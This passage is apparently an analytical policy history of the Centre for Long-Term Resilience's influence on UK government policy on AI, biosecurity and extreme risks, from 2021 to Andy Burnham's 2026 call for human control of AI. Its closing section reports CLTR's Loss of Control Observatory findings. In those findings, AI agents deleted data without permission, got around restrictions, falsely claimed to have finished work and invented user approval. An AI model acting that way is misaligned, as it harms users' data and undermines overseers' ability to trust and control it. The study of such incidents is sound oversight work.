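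The government did agree to treat chronic risks separately, which led to the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025, published more than three years later under a different governing party. CLTR has a better claim to influence here because it commented on draft assessments in spring 2024, though the idea of a separate process came from the earlier review.

### One sentence in the National AI Strategy

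The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, was mostly about investment, skills and economic growth. In one sentence, the government also said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. It was unusual for a British ministry to write this more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

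Three months earlier, *Future Proof* had raised the same concern. Ord and his colleagues wrote that human-level AI would be an extreme risk if it were not aligned with human objectives and values, and cited a survey in which the median scientist expected AI to reach general human-level intelligence by 2040. They knew an AI strategy was coming and wrote the report partly to influence it. Ord had also used the phrase "unaligned artificial general intelligence" in his evidence to the Lords.

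The wording is better evidence of influence here than it is for the risk assessment. Many people might tell a government to plan further ahead, but in 2021 alignment was discussed mainly by a small research field and its supporters. People from several of the field's leading British institutions contributed to *Future Proof*. Officials could also have picked up the phrase from Google DeepMind in London or from an adviser who had read a popular book on the subject. Someone close to the field probably influenced the sentence, and CLTR is one of several candidates.

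The sentence itself contained no commitment, but the government made more practical promises around it. The Office for AI, a small unit that then led on AI policy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risk, including a look at the state's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The government would also try to monitor AI progress more closely.

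These subjects overlap with three of the recommendations in *Future Proof*, so the passage is a better match than the famous sentence alone. But Ord and colleagues had wanted much more. They had proposed a monitoring body, or a large expansion of an existing one, at £600,000 a year, and a scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists with lawmakers, at £1.5 million a year. Promises to look into a subject commit a department to little and are often the easiest to drop. Ministers did act on several of these promises from 2023, but by then they had other reasons to do so.

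### Biological security

The closest match is in the Biological Security Strategy. Ord and colleagues had proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council, in which government, universities and business would develop policy together, and two years later the government announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council.

*Future Proof* gave the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a possible model, so an official could have independently taken the name from the same body. But the purpose was also similar, and the idea seems to have been fairly new. Ord's evidence of January 2021 had proposed only a liaison officer between biologists and the security services. This would be CLTR's best example of a recommendation that the government adopted.

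CLTR had little to do with the government's decision to write a new strategy, though it could hope to affect the contents. The government had announced a review of its 2018 strategy before *Future Proof* came out. The Lords committee also called for the strategy to be renewed, after finding that ministers had never fully implemented it. The government accepted this recommendation in March 2022 and promised to publish the new strategy that year, but missed the deadline by about six months.

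Its other biological proposals were less successful. Ord and colleagues wanted one body in charge, preferably a National Centre for Biosecurity, though they said the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job instead. Parliament's joint committee on national security had recommended such a centre in December 2020, and the government had declined to accept the recommendation in March 2021, three months before Ord and colleagues repeated it. The strategy made a lead minister responsible, which partly meets the demand for accountability but does not bring the experts together in one organisation.

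They wanted companies that make genetic material to order to check every request for dangerous sequences, with regulation to follow if self-regulation left gaps. The guidance of October 2024 set out how providers and customers should do this, but it was voluntary. Careless or hostile suppliers, the main reason for wanting a rule, could ignore it.

The strategy left out the £3 million prize that Ord and colleagues proposed for the first team to turn raw metagenomic data into results a doctor could use. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the DNA in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, so it can find a virus that nobody thought to test for. They argued that in early 2020 it would have shown at once that Covid-19 was a new relative of SARS. The strategy instead promised a national network for detecting outbreaks, which had the same purpose.

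### CLTR's claim about the Defence AI Strategy

CLTR's claim about the Defence AI Strategy is worth examining in detail because both the proposals and the result are specific. In the version that Founders Pledge repeated to donors, CLTR contributed to a strategy that mentioned AI as a potential extreme risk and proposed safety measures. Four of the defence proposals in *Future Proof* concern AI directly, and all four had already appeared in some form in Ord's evidence:

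- Keep AI out of the systems that command, control and communicate with nuclear forces, and persuade other countries to do the same.
- Set up a Defence Software Safety Authority to regulate military systems that use AI.
- Test AI systems for flaws throughout their working lives, including by attacking them.
- Bring the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons closer to those used abroad.

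Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to commit credibly to keeping AI out of nuclear command entirely, because they feared that automation would raise the risk of an accidental launch. The ministry promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That promise still allows AI in nuclear command. A system could, for instance, analyse early-warning data and mislead the person who makes the final decision.

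The ministry's promise is closer to an American proposal. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, urged Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Ord and colleagues quoted this recommendation in a footnote, so officials had a closer model for their wording in one of CLTR's own sources. Britain, France and the United States made a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in July 2022, a month after the strategy, which suggests that talks between allies had affected the wording too.

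A Lords committee on AI had also questioned the definition of autonomous weapons before CLTR did. The ministry's doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Ord and colleagues objected that this was close to human-level intelligence, so no weapon in development would qualify. The Lords committee had made much the same complaint in 2018 and told the government to align its definition with everyone else's. Its chair, Lord Clement-Jones, later sat on the risk committee. The policy statement of 2022 opposed weapons that choose and attack targets without appropriate human involvement. This position was more useful than the old definition, but the ministry did not adopt a new definition.

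The government never created the safety authority. The plan for it may not have been very firm, since Ord put its cost at £538,000 a year in January 2021 and *Future Proof* put it at £5 million that June. Ord and colleagues had also suggested that the authority regulate through a Joint Service Publication, the standard form for rules that apply across defence, and the ministry issued one on dependable AI in November 2024. The recommendation for lifetime testing is harder to assess, because any competent buyer of military software would want some of it.

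That leaves the phrase "extreme risk", which CLTR had done a good deal to promote. By June 2022, however, officials drafting a strategy at the ministry could have met the term without reading anything by CLTR. Six months earlier, the Lords committee had used it in the title of its report and defined it, and the government had since published a formal reply.

CLTR plausibly helped to draw the ministry's attention to severe accidents with AI, particularly if its staff had talked to the drafters. The published texts don't support a stronger claim, because the ministry adopted none of the four proposals as written, and other people had published closer or earlier versions of the proposals on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons.

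### What comparing texts misses

The same difficulty affects every row of the table. The Lords committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, many of whom wanted longer horizons, independent scrutiny and more outside experts. Some submissions were also not independent of each other. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, directs readers to the costed recommendations in *Future Proof*. An official who received both might have counted two expert bodies in agreement, when one was partly passing on the other's work. Such repetition can be an effective way to influence policy, but it makes credit harder to assign.

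Shared facts can also be mistaken for copying. Ord's evidence, *Future Proof* and the Lords report all cite the register's forecast that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. The figure was in a public document, and after Covid it was the obvious one to quote against the government.

Covid is the largest complication, because it gave officials their own reasons to do much of what CLTR wanted. In its response to the Lords, the Cabinet Office wrote that it had identified many of the improvements separately, through internal exercises and other reports such as one by the National Audit Office. This deserves some scepticism, because departments often say they had already thought of an idea. But the government had commissioned several reviews of its own, and MPs were pressing it to act on them.

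Some of the reforms were already under way before June 2021, as Ord and colleagues acknowledged. In their report, they welcomed the Integrated Review of March 2021 for promising a resilience strategy and noting an outside review of the risk assessment, and they referred to the AI strategy and biosecurity review still to come. Aiming at documents that officials are about to write is sensible for a small think tank, but it means that many of its subjects would have appeared in official texts anyway.

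Counting influence only from the publication of *Future Proof* can understate it, though. Ord had advised parts of the government before the report came out, and he gave evidence to the Lords about two months before the Integrated Review. If officials had already heard these arguments in private, some of the promises that look like the government's own ideas may have come partly from the same people. The drafts and related emails could show this, but the government has not published them. Comparing finished texts also misses any bad idea that an adviser persuaded officials to delete.

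## The government's turn to frontier AI risk in 2023: competing explanations

In 2021 CLTR asked for technical experts in government and closer monitoring of AI, and got little more than promises to look into both. Two years later ministers were hiring AI researchers, arranging to test companies' models, and bringing 28 countries together at Bletchley Park to discuss catastrophic risks. There are at least four explanations: EA-funded bodies had prepared the ideas and the people, the heads of AI laboratories persuaded ministers, new models were enough to change minds, or a few advisers drove the change. These overlap a good deal, but they predict different dates, different wording in official texts, and different accounts afterwards from the people involved.

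### From the white paper to Bletchley

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out the UK government's planned policy. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness. Donelan planned no dedicated AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

Within weeks, in April, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. The Government Office for Science also began a study of frontier AI that month (GO-Science, 2023), which eventually drew on more than 50 experts.

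Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. In a joint statement, they reported discussing risks up to "existential threats", and the company heads agreed to work with the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that ControlAI still uses in its briefings, signed by more than 350 scientists and industry leaders. On 31 May Hayward contrasted the signatories' alarm with a government that was "keenly light touch" (*Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, 2023).

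In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and Hogarth set out its work in its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). In late October Sunak launched a three-part report with a speech on AI risk. The report included the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on what the most capable models could do and how they might cause harm.

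The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 1 November, the summit's opening day. Its signatories included the United States and China. Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, and nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release.

A week later, two of the summit's organisers answered MPs' questions. Matt Clifford, who ran a company that invests in technology start-ups, had been Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian was the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the best public record of what they were trying to do.

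### How the official wording changed

Ministers knew of existential risk before May. In the March white paper, officials had included it among the dangers that a proposed unit would monitor across the economy, but they said little about it. Their next paragraph began with a reminder that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk, and Donelan's foreword mentioned more familiar dangers, such as physical harm and damage to mental health.

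By October officials were discussing loss of control at length, though still cautiously. They reported that many experts feared it could be "permanent and catastrophic", but that others doubted the necessary systems would ever exist. *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, a post on an online forum, reproduces the passage.

| Date in 2023 | Text | How it described the most serious risks |
|---|---|---|
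| 29 March | UK government, white paper | "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" |
| 24 May | UK government, joint statement with company heads | "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce, progress report | "risk at the frontier of AI" |
| October | UK government, discussion paper, on catastrophic loss of control | "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" |
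| 1 November | UK government, Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" |

"Existential" appears in the quotations from March and May but not in the declaration, where the strongest word is "catastrophic". British diplomats had to agree the declaration's text with 27 other countries, which probably made it milder.

The larger change was in the priority these risks received. In March they took up part of a box in a long document about regulation. By October, misuse and loss of control were the summit's two main subjects, according to the government's guide for participants, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

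The taskforce's purpose also changed. In the May statement, Sunak and the company heads presented it as a way to improve public services with AI and to work on safety. In September, Hogarth described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The taskforce therefore had its funding before it concentrated on risk, and a good explanation has to account for what happened between late May and early September.

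However, officials kept writing about growth. In the introduction to the discussion paper, they called a loss of public trust the "overarching risk" because it could deny people the benefits of AI, a concern that a minister interested only in the economy could share.

### New models

If the new models alone explained why governments changed their views, governments should have reacted at about the same time and in similar ways. The timing was similar. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the end of 2023 the G7, the White House and the European Union were all working on rules or commitments for the most capable models.

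Clifford gave MPs much the same explanation, which an official could accept without having heard of effective altruism. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models they would release in 2024. More investment generally produced more capable models, but nobody could predict what a particular model would be able to do. OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent six months testing GPT-4. Clifford thought commercial pressure would make such a long delay harder next time, and companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats.

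The explanation accounts less well for what governments did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered far more than the safety of advanced models. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, read out a draft American memorandum that would make federal agencies report on their use of AI in immigration decisions, facial matching and the screening of tenants. The European Union was writing a law that covered many ordinary uses of AI. These governments had seen the same models as Britain, yet only Britain made catastrophic risk the main subject of a world summit.

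The white paper came out four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4, and ministers still chose to wait before legislating. Some of this delay must be the ordinary slowness of government, since officials would have written most of the text before GPT-4 appeared. The release of these models is a good explanation for why Britain acted in 2023, but it does little to explain why the government concentrated on the risks it did.

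### The heads of the laboratories

Sunak supports the second explanation. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, traces the institute to the May 2023 meeting. Sunak recalled the company heads telling him there that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The taskforce's purpose changed after the meeting, which fits his account. But a dramatic meeting is easier to remember than months of official papers, and Sunak was speaking three years later, after taking an advisory role at Anthropic.

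AI companies had already been talking to Downing Street for some time. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that Henry de Zoete, an adviser who joined Number 10 in 2022, heard that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played Sunak a convincing fake of Sunak's voice. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who did not head a laboratory, warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence soon after ChatGPT came out.

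Most of Dunn's sources spoke anonymously, and the article argues that the AI industry has captured Westminster, so it may give the companies too much prominence. But even in this account, de Zoete asked for the briefing, so the companies were persuasive partly because someone in Number 10 already wanted to hear from them.

The companies also disagreed with one another. One former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the emphasis on safety was "putting people off AI". Meta gave away its models for others to adapt, so it had more to lose if governments came to see releasing a powerful model as dangerous. If industry lobbying explains the summit, some companies lobbied against the wishes of another very large one.

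The result did suit the companies that took part in one respect. They had agreed to testing voluntarily, and Clifford accepted that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". The government had not asked for full access to the models' inner workings, and its legislative plans, set out in the King's Speech on 7 November, included no AI bill.

Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He pointed out that testing placed a burden on a few very large developers and left small firms alone. This is a good answer to the complaint that big companies wanted rules to keep out smaller rivals, but it does little to address the suspicion that they offered voluntary testing to avoid a law.

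### Clifford, Hogarth and other advisers

If advisers drove the change, policy should have moved when they arrived and reflected their preferences. Hogarth's case fits this quite well. When he started in June, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. He then recruited faster than departments usually do. Eleven weeks after he started, he reported that the taskforce had a team with more than 50 years of such experience between them. He had also recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

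But Hogarth arrived too late to have caused the original interest, because the taskforce already had its money and Sunak had already met the company heads. Clifford took up his official position even later. He told MPs that he had "landed" in the department ten weeks earlier, which would be at the end of August, long after Sunak had announced the summit. Dunn says Clifford also advised Sunak on AI, so he may have had some influence before then, but on this evidence he mainly shaped the summit.

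Clifford had many decisions to make about the summit. He and his colleagues invited China to the first day and to a ministers' meeting on the second, while Sunak discussed security testing separately with companies and allied governments. Clifford's team also added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's firm to the seven companies that had made safety commitments to the White House. Without Clifford, the summit might still have happened, but perhaps with a vaguer agreement on testing.

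Less prominent advisers are more likely to have started the government's turn to frontier AI risk. De Zoete had been in Number 10 since 2022. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher Hogarth found at DSIT, had interrupted a PhD to join the department in April, and Hogarth credited him with influencing many of its investments in AI safety. Hogarth had reason to overstate Rajkumar's influence because he was trying to recruit more people like him, but the dates fit this explanation.

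The explanation also leaves out Sunak, who chose the advisers. He gave the taskforce to Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who later sold the stake, when he could have picked someone who wanted to build a British rival to ChatGPT. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, official advice on the job Sunak took after leaving office, calls him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". Clifford likewise described the summit as Sunak's decision. Although officials tend to credit prime ministers with whatever happens under them, the advisers, the company head and the former prime minister broadly agree about who was interested and when.

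### The EA-funded bodies

If this explanation is right, the field's ideas should have appeared in official texts before most politicians cared about AI, and its people should have been available once they did. Both happened. The National AI Strategy mentioned "non-aligned" general intelligence in 2021, and the white paper mentioned existential risk before Sunak met the company heads. CSER, the Cambridge centre whose staff had long worked with CLTR, published a response in which a researcher welcomed the white paper's passage on existential risk and looked forward to advising the government on the new unit.

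The taskforce then sought help from many of the same circles. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its advisory board. Its first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Its researchers included people from Redwood Research, another American safety organisation. Open Philanthropy, which also paid for much of CLTR's work, had funded several of these groups.

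Mian told MPs that DSIT had depended on outside organisations for some of its technical knowledge, and that these were "quite a small set of organisations", some of them very small. Hardly anyone else in 2023 had spent years working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so the government had few other people to ask if it wanted to run such tests within months.

It is unclear whether officials took the word "frontier" from the policy organisations. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a paper with contributors from CLTR and the Cambridge centre, used the term for highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The taskforce added "Frontier" to its name two months later. But people from OpenAI and Microsoft also contributed to the paper, so officials could have picked up the word from the companies. Officials also defined it differently, to cover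 the most capable models whether or not they were dangerous.

The main problem with this explanation is timing. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had been making these arguments in much the same way for years, so their advocacy can't by itself explain the government's sudden change. In March 2023 officials knew about existential risk and had written it into a white paper, but they still treated it as a minor subject. CLTR was also responding to events. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper consultation, remarked on how much had happened since March, including "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI".

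There is less evidence that CLTR influenced the government's turn than that the field as a whole did. The taskforce did not name CLTR among its first partners, which were mostly American technical groups. Mian named the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK as examples of British bodies that DSIT had consulted. Whittlestone was advising officials at the time, according to TIME, and may have improved the discussion paper or the summit agenda without public credit.

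Removing one cause at a time gives a rough comparison of the four explanations. Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, Sunak would hardly have held a summit that year. With a less interested prime minister, or without de Zoete bringing the companies in, Britain might have kept to the white paper. If nobody had worked on AI safety in the previous decade, Hogarth would have had far fewer people to hire and fewer tests to run, and the government might have given more attention to bias or jobs. If only CLTR had been absent, the summit would probably have looked much the same.

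### Did present harms lose out?

Many critics thought the government had chosen the wrong risks. AI systems were already helping to decide who got a job, a loan or a tenancy, and could treat people unfairly without their knowing it. Ministers have limited time and Parliament passes a limited number of laws, so work on hypothetical catastrophes could delay protection from harms that were already happening. Critics also argued that the emphasis suited AI companies, because a company can talk about future superintelligence without changing the product it sells today.

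Clark and his committee pressed a moderate version of this. They valued the work on frontier models but wanted the government to deal with "here-and-now risks" at the same time, and found several gaps:

- DSIT could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, with a general election expected the following year.
- Public bodies had published only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms, more than a year after it began.
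- The government had abolished the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a DSIT body that worked on fairness and transparency.
- Ministers had no plans for a bill, even though the white paper had anticipated a legal duty on regulators to take account of its principles.

Mian replied that existing regulators were already acting on present harms, citing the Information Commissioner's work on data protection. Clifford added that, outside the most general models, AI mostly made familiar problems larger. People could fake a photograph of a candidate before AI, so regulators might need more staff and skill to handle a larger number of fakes, but not necessarily new powers. Clark thought this was worth checking rather than assuming.

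Both witnesses denied that the agendas were rivals. Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, because models due in 2024, then only weeks away, might be dangerous. Mian called the supposed split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical groups worried about extinction "massively oversold". The summit programme supported their view, as it included a session on harms to society. The taskforce had shown participants a model that gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. It had also brought in two researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of models' social effects.

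In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the chair of that session, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported that the societal risks of known frontier models were "an existential threat to democracy". People concerned about present harms could also use the language of catastrophe when it helped them get attention.

The two agendas share some methods. A team that can test a model for help with bioweapons can also test it for class bias, and both kinds of work need access from the companies, so a government could do both. But Clifford himself said the summit concentrated on catastrophic risk, and Mian told MPs that the government had found a gap in safety, while it left other harms to regulators. The guide for participants directed wider societal risks to other international forums, such as the OECD. This division of work is reasonable if the regulators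 and forums can do their part, but the government couldn't show MPs that they all could.

The dates give less support to the critics' stronger charge, that frontier risk took attention away from present harms. The algorithm standard was already missing from the white paper in March, before Sunak met the company heads, and ministers had already decided not to legislate at first. Present harms were a low priority before and after the summit. The summit may have made this easier to defend by letting ministers claim to lead the world on AI safety, but the government might have done no more about tenant screening even if it had ignored extinction risk.

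### Growth and security under Labour

Sunak's government continued to speak of both safety and innovation for the rest of its term. In its response to the white paper consultation, it took pride in the institute and the summit while calling its approach "strongly pro-innovation". Labour won the election in July 2024 and soon put the economic argument first.

Dunn describes a cabinet meeting that November at which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Keir Starmer's ministers how AI could speed up government and raise growth. The previous year Hassabis had briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Hassabis could believe in both the danger and the benefits, but the two briefings suggest that a company head's influence depends heavily on what ministers want at the time. Sunak had wanted Britain to have a role in a new technology, while Starmer's cabinet had budgets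 to cut and badly needed good news.

When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the institute closer to the work of the intelligence agencies and further from the broad definition of safety that Clifford had given MPs, which included unacceptable bias. People concerned about present harms had more reason to object than those who feared loss of control, because the institute continued to study that risk.

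The AI Security Institute's staff publicly adopted the new government's priorities. The introduction to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* begins with growth and better public services, then turns to "serious security risks" that could prevent people from trusting AI. The 2023 discussion paper made a similar argument about trust, so the change was smaller than the institute's new name suggested.

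Ministers' speeches moved further in January 2026, when the technology secretary, Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power". "Control" was also acquiring a second meaning. In April the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026) used the word to mean Britain's power over a technology that foreign companies mostly owned. A country could gain a good deal of this kind of control even while humans lost control of AI itself.

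The government still discussed loss of control in the older sense, but in less prominent places. Answering a written question in December 2025, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan accepted that it "warrants close attention" and pointed to the institute's research on whether models could evade human control (Narayan, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). In March 2026 another questioner asked how the department defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan again noted that many experts took the possibility seriously (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

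The institute meanwhile became more useful to ministers. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff, according to The Star, and had found serious weaknesses in every leading model it tested. It was the only government body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) counted the institute among his main assets and argued that access to such models helped growth as well as national security. This usefulness probably protected the institute under Labour better than a warning about extinction would have.

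### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham soon gave AI risk more prominence. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that he proposed a single set of global principles for frontier AI at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to restrain it. On 30 November Burnham went further before a committee of senior MPs. His central demand, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

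Burnham was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction. He told MPs this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wanted other countries to agree that people must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, and that AI should be kept from bad actors. He also wanted them to agree that developers should disclose risks, report incidents quickly and have their work checked by independent experts. He hoped to secure this agreement in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

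In October 2023 officials called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical. Three years later Andy Burnham, a prime minister from another party, made preventing it his main international aim for AI. The concern that Sunak's government raised in 2023 has therefore outlasted a period in which ministers talked much more about growth. But Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, points out that Burnham's plans could shift before the G20 summit next November, given how eventful his first four months were.

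The events before his statement also resemble those of 2023. Models had improved quickly, and Burnham suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He spoke to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, two days before the hearing, and planned to call Altman. All three had met Sunak. De Zoete, an adviser in 2023, was advising again as the institute's director.

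De Zoete and the institute's research director had sent Burnham a letter, which he asked them to publish. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes their warning that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though they were "highly uncertain". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Once again it is hard to say whether the technology, the companies or the advisers mattered most. But Burnham could compare what the company heads told him with the work of a government institute that had spent three years testing their models. Sunak could not do this in May 2023, when DSIT employed a single specialist in frontier AI. The comparison is weakest on recursive self-improvement, the danger that worried Burnham most, because it would probably begin inside the companies, which do not tell the institute how they train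 their best models.

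## CLTR's research for officials: incident counts and emergency powers

AISI tests models under controlled conditions, so ministers can learn little from its results about how the same models behave once millions of people use them. Since 2023 CLTR has argued that the government should collect this information, and in 2026 CLTR began collecting some itself. Collecting data gives the small think tank a different kind of influence from its usual briefings and comments on drafts, because a department that uses CLTR's categories or figures also accepts its judgement about what to count.

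### The 2023 framework

CLTR wrote an early version of the argument with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Their paper, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), came out in August 2023, between Sunak's announcement of the Bletchley summit and the summit itself. They thought the government was sending mixed messages, because its white paper promised light regulation while the prime minister talked about safety when dealing with other countries. They put this down to the lack of a clear, agreed way of sorting the risks.

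They proposed sorting risks by when they arise in the life of an AI system, whether or not anyone would call them existential. The stages were first design, training and testing, then early use, and finally the system's longer-term spread through society. Sorting risks this way helps officials see who can act. For example, a developer may be able to remove a dangerous ability during training, but can do little at that stage about job losses, which depend on how thousands of employers use the product.

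Janjeva and colleagues did not rank the risks, so an official worried about biased hiring software and one worried about loss of control over AI could both use the framework. This was tactful when people were arguing over which risks deserved attention, but less useful to a minister with a fixed budget, who has to rank them.

Their recommendations had three aims: understanding what AI is doing, promoting good practice and enforcing rules. They wanted the government to rule out autonomous agents in critical functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and to explore licensing, registration and liability for developers. They also wanted a systematic way to collect and share analysis of AI incidents, which became a main theme of CLTR's later work.

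### The case for incident reporting

CLTR set out a fuller proposal in *AI incident reporting*, published in June 2024. Shaffer Shane drew on aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate reports of things going wrong. A near miss reported by one pilot can lead every airline to change a procedure before there is a fatal accident. He argued that a similar system would show regulators how AI was causing harm in practice, help the government coordinate its response to a major incident, and give early warning of worse ones.

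DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of such incidents. Some regulators would receive reports in their own fields, but Shaffer Shane expected them to miss the new kinds of harm that frontier AI might cause. His examples went well beyond loss of control and included wrongly withdrawn benefits, disinformation campaigns, and AI companions that give dangerous advice to people who trust them.

Medicine is a closer comparison than aviation. Everyone can agree that a plane has crashed, but an AI system may mislead thousands of people without anyone noticing, and experts may disagree about whether it failed or did what the user asked. Doctors, too, often can't tell whether a drug caused one patient's rash, but a hundred similar reports are a good reason to investigate.

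Shaffer Shane made three recommendations to DSIT:

- Set up a system for government to report incidents in its own use of AI. The simplest way might be to extend the existing standard for disclosing algorithms, which public bodies had largely neglected.
- Ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps are.
- Build a team in DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

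These requests were modest, and officials could have started on all of them without a new law. But Labour won the general election a few weeks later, and the ministers CLTR had been briefing left office.

To show the size of the problem, he wrote that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. That count leaves out failures that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. It must also use a broad definition, because the AI Incident Database, a separate public catalogue, had only reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

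Catalogues even differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in it that covers nearly 700 cases found by CLTR. The figure of 10,000 is therefore good evidence that AI systems often fail in public, but it can't show whether failures are becoming more common.

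### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds incidents

In February 2026, CLTR launched its Loss of Control Observatory and published a paper on governing loss of control. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain how the observatory works. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system secretly works towards something its user or developer did not intend.

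Researchers had already seen such behaviour in laboratory tests. Critics replied that many of the tests were artificial and that some had practically invited the model to misbehave. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore looked at ordinary use, relying on the fact that people often post screenshots on X, formerly Twitter, when their AI does something alarming.

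They searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four steps:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Find posts that mention AI, use a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Use a cheap language model to remove posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 |
| Use a stronger model to score the evidence from 0 to 9, and keep scores of 5 or more | 895 |
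| Merge posts about the same event | 698 |

The 183,420 items CLTR calls transcripts are, more exactly, posts that passed a deliberately lenient filter. Fewer than one in 200 scored 5 or more.

To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an ordinary mistake had to be the less plausible explanation. The evidence could still be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so CLTR would have reported 182 if it had required a 6. Thirty incidents scored 7 or 8, and none scored 9.

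Most of the incidents involved AI agents, which can act on a user's computer or accounts as well as answer questions. Agents deleted data without permission, found ways around restrictions, claimed to have finished work they had not done, or invented their user's approval. The harm was mostly small or reversible because the agents worked mainly with code and files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and in the few more serious cases they could not rule out that the system had simply misunderstood its instructions.

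### How reliable the coding is

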